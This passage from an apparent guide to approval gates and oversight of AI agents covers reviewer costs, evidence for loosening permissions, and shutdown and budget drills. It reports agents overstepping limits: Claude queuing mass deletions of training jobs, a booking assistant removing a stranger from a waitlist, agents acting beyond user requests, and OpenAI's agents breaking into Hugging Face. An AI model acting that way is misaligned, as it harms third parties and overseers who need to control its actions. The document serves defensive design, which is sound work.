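Waiting for approval causes the longest delays at night. If an agent asks for approval at 11 p.m. and the approver sees it at 8 a.m., the company loses nine hours of running time to a decision that might take 20 seconds. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode to run research agents overnight and has code changes ready for review by morning. Not every hour of overnight running is worth saving, though. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds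 of review in one night.

Controls also block harmless work, and the user may then abandon the task. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful blocks with pairs of tasks that had the same request and command. In one task of each pair, the command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Reviewers that read only the text tended to block both tasks.

The researchers' own system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's container before running the command there. An AI reviewer then reads a short report on what the command changed, which protected files it read and what connections it attempted. If the reviewer rejects the command, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks, and harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous ones, compared with at least 35.3%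 under six existing systems.

The researchers built these pairs around the weakness that Caper addresses, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary work. On a separate set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with the others. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake, so more protection doesn't always mean more blocked work. Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it runs commands with outbound network access turned off.

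When users switch off a control, the company loses its protection and may not notice. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. If a gate catches half of the dangerous actions it checks but a quarter of sessions skip it, it catches 37.5% overall, assuming the sessions are equally risky. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies. A sandbox needs fewer prompts, but Anthropic describes it as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

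### The claim of 25% more code changes

Anthropic states that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship about 25% more PRs". It doesn't specify whether "ship" means submitting pull requests or merging them, or explain how it chose the comparison group.

A difference between adopters and other users doesn't prove that auto mode caused it. Suppose the developers who chose auto mode were already producing ten pull requests a month and everyone else eight. The adopters would be 25% ahead even if auto mode had no effect.

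People who adopt auto mode could easily differ from those who don't in ways that affect how much code they produce. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Each prompt from users who appeared to be experts at their task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts also succeeded more often, while novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who set off long chains of actions have the most to gain from fewer approval prompts, so they may be more likely to choose auto mode. They might have produced more code even without it.

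*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) addresses a similar problem at Microsoft by estimating what adopters would have done without the tools. Engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged roughly 24% more pull requests than that estimate. This is better evidence of an effect, but it measures the effect of adopting a coding agent at all, not of using auto mode. The similarity to Anthropic's 25% is a coincidence and doesn't support the claim about auto mode.

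Savelieva acknowledges that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Only 59.4% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits (the versions saved to the project). When agents wrote almost all the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. A team could therefore merge more changes while creating more work for itself later.

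A company could get a better answer by randomly choosing which teams start with auto mode. After a few months, it could compare how many of each team's changes were still in use, how many hours people spent on review, and how many harmful actions occurred.

### When a gate pays for itself

For ordinary financial losses, a designer can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, h the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, c the cost of one review and L the loss if the harmful action goes ahead. On average, each review prevents a loss of p × h × L. The gate pays for itself when:

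p × h × L > c, or L > c ÷ (p × h)

Suppose a review takes two minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $2. The table gives the loss above which an approval gate saves more than it costs.

| Reviewer's catch rate | If 1% of actions are harmful | If 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $250 | $2,500 |
| 50% | $400 | $4,000 |
| 13.6% | About $1,470 | About $14,700 |

All these inputs are assumptions. The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked, but another company's reviewers may do better or worse.

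If 1% of actions are harmful and each harmful action could cost $1,000, a reviewer who catches half of the harmful actions prevents an average loss of $5 per review. One who catches 13.6% prevents only $1.36, which is less than the review costs. The company should try to improve the review before removing the approval step, because the same step would save more than it costs if reviewers read the requests.

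The $2 cost per review leaves out wrongly blocked work. If the reviewer rejects 10% of harmless actions and each rejection costs $20 in lost work, the average cost rises to about $4. The threshold at a 50% catch rate then doubles to about $800.

An approval requirement is also worth less when another control already catches most dangerous actions. In Anthropic's comparison, people blocked only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed. If people had to check every action the automated reviewer approved, at the same $2 per check and with 1% of those actions dangerous, their review would be worth its cost only if each dangerous action would cause a loss of more than about $35,000.

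During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of software containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Requiring a person's approval for mass deletions like these would be easy to justify.

The formula is unreliable for catastrophic harm because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose an action could cause a loss of $50 million. If it goes wrong once in a million times, a reviewer who catches half of the failures prevents an average loss of $25 per review, far more than the $2 cost. If it goes wrong once in 100 million times, the average is 25 cents and the review no longer looks worth its cost. No company is likely to have enough records to tell these rates apart, and an attacker could change the rate overnight.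 An average also understates the risk to a company that one such loss would bankrupt.

Other harms have no agreed price or fall on people the calculation leaves out. When the gym-booking assistant removed a stranger from a waiting list, its user lost nothing, so a calculation of the user's losses could not have justified requiring approval. The formula suits moderate, recoverable losses. For actions that are irreversible, catastrophic or harmful to other people, the impact tier should determine what approval is needed.

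### Loosening controls on evidence

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. They should increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It didn't specify how much evidence is enough. A designer could proceed like this:

1. Start with a narrow permission. The online shop's agent might draft refunds while an employee approves each one.
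2. Count successful and failed actions separately for each impact tier. A thousand harmless file reads are no evidence that the agent can handle payments.
3. Widen one permission at a time, such as automatic refunds of up to $40 for damaged goods. If the agent also gained access to the email tool that week, nobody could be sure which change had caused a problem.
4. Return to the stricter rule after an incident or a change of model, and restart the count.

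Each new permission should be specific. OpenAI recommends allowing precise commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than any Python program. Codex saves transcripts of its automated reviews by default, and OpenAI suggests analysing them before changing permissions. A designer can then see which commands the agent regularly needs and allow those.

An agent's approval rate is a poor measure of how often it succeeds. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that infers how much autonomy a user wants from past approvals. In its evaluation, a simulated permissive user approved 95% of requests, so the system stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans. It still checked plans that involved security-sensitive files. That exception matters because a user who clicks "approve" without reading produces the same history as one whose agent behaves well. Approvals show what the user prefers,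 but someone still has to examine the results to find out whether the agent made mistakes.

AWS's strictest category of agent changes covers increases in autonomy and changes of model. It requires automated tests and approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 coding-agent runs, supports this approach. According to a Romanian press report, Playtech.ro's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, the study found that changing the model inside the same product changed the rate of actions beyond the user's request by up to 15.9 percentage points. Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1%. A significant change to the agent's instructions is therefore also a good reason to restart the count.

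### What 300 successful actions can show

Suppose the shop's agent has made 300 refunds and none was a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

If an agent completes 300 refunds without a mistake, the shop can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would make that record unlikely. The shop can't say that the rate is zero, or even below 1 in 1,000, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 refunds would still have a 74% chance of completing 300 without a mistake.

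Under the statistical "rule of three", the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n after n actions without a failure. Supporting a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 actions without a failure, and supporting one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. At ten refunds a day, the shop would reach 300 in a month but would need 300 days to reach 3,000. One failure among the first 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

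Whether a limit of 1% is good enough depends on the action. At that rate, about three of every 300 refunds would be mistakes. Those three would cost the shop $120 if each refund were $40, and $30,000 if each were $10,000. The same record could justify automatic approval for the small refunds but not for the large ones.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If the shop's checks find only half of the mistaken refunds, 300 refunds with no detected mistakes support an error rate below about 2%. The calculation also assumes that future refunds will resemble past ones, but an attacker may send the agent something it has never seen.

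### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. They interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to The Decoder. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

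Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents, but acknowledges other explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. All the sessions came from one product used mostly for software, where people can test an agent's work before releasing it.

Users' reasons for interrupting also make it hard to treat the rise in interruptions as a safety improvement. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These users were paying attention, but the figures don't show how often they stopped a harmful action.

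In an independent study by Baumann and colleagues, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to about 46% of the agent's responses after it had finished, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Objecting afterwards works for unreleased code, but it is too late for a payment. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that it asks more often than users interrupt. The two studies cover different users and periods, so both may be right, but a designer shouldn't count on the agent to ask.

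Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from fewer approval prompts, but the evidence on how people review actions also supports this advice. The advice is compatible with the security agencies' call for approval before high-impact actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for only those calls would rarely interrupt anyone, though it would still have covered about 8,000 calls in the sample. Claude classified the calls, and it couldn't always tell real actions from tests.

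Interruption depends on someone watching, so it can't protect an unattended run. A developer who usually supervises by interrupting still needs approval gates and budgets for a loop that runs overnight.

### Tests and drills

A control can appear correctly configured and still fail in use. These tests are designed to do no damage, as long as the company runs them with dummy accounts and files.

| Test | What should happen | Signs of failure |
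|---|---|---|
| Plant a harmless request that looks dangerous | The reviewer rejects it | Near-total approval, or decisions within seconds |
| Reuse an expired approval | The software refuses the action | The action runs |
| Send a request when the approver is away | It goes to a deputy, and the software refuses the action if nobody answers | The action runs, or the request sits unread for days |
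| Exhaust the budget | The agent and its sub-agents stop | Spending continues, or a restart brings a fresh budget |
| Shut down a loop | Everything it started stops and stays stopped | A background process survives, the timer restarts the loop, or nobody knows who owns it |

To plant requests, a company can change only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did in its study of paid testers. It should include some unusual but legitimate requests to check that reviewers aren't rejecting everything unfamiliar. It should also plant requests late in long sessions, when Anthropic's testers caught the fewest.

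A handful of planted requests gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, a standard statistical calculation puts the true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. A sample that small can reveal that reviewers approve nearly everything, but not that a change to the approval screen led to a small improvement. The results should help the company fix the process. If it punishes reviewers who miss a planted request, they may start rejecting legitimate work to protect themselves.

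The approval test should include variations on an expired approval. A tester can change one digit of the amount, submit the same approval twice, or restore the agent's run to an earlier state and try again. The software should refuse each attempt.

The test with an absent approver should run at night or during a holiday, because an approver who knows about the test will probably be waiting for the notification. AWS accepts that low-risk changes to an agent can be approved automatically after a timeout. A tester should check that nobody can get a high-risk change approved this way by labelling it low-risk.

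The budget test should include a sub-agent and a deliberate crash, because a limit that works for a single agent is most likely to fail in those cases.

A shutdown drill needs a harmless loop with a sub-agent, a background script, a scheduled task and a request waiting for approval. The deputy should run the drill without help from the engineer who built the loop. The company can time how long everything takes to stop, then check after the next scheduled start that nothing has restarted. If stopping everything takes 40 minutes and the agent can make a payment in one minute, the company can't rely on the shutdown to protect its money. AWS recommends quarterly tests of whether a team can reverse changes to an agent, and that is a reasonable interval for shutdown drills too. The company should also repeat the drills after a change of model or software.

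Between tests, designers can use logs to find problems. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs that include the user's request, the agent's tool activity, approval decisions and blocked network connections. OpenAI's security team uses them to investigate alerts, and the company also uses them to track which tools are used by its staff's agents. A designer could use similar logs to measure how long each approval decision takes and how often users add broad permissions.

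Decision times are easier to interpret than approval rates. Someone who approves a $10,000 refund in two seconds can't have checked the order, the account and the amount.

The company should also compare its list of running loops with its list of current employees every month, and pause any loop whose owner has left.
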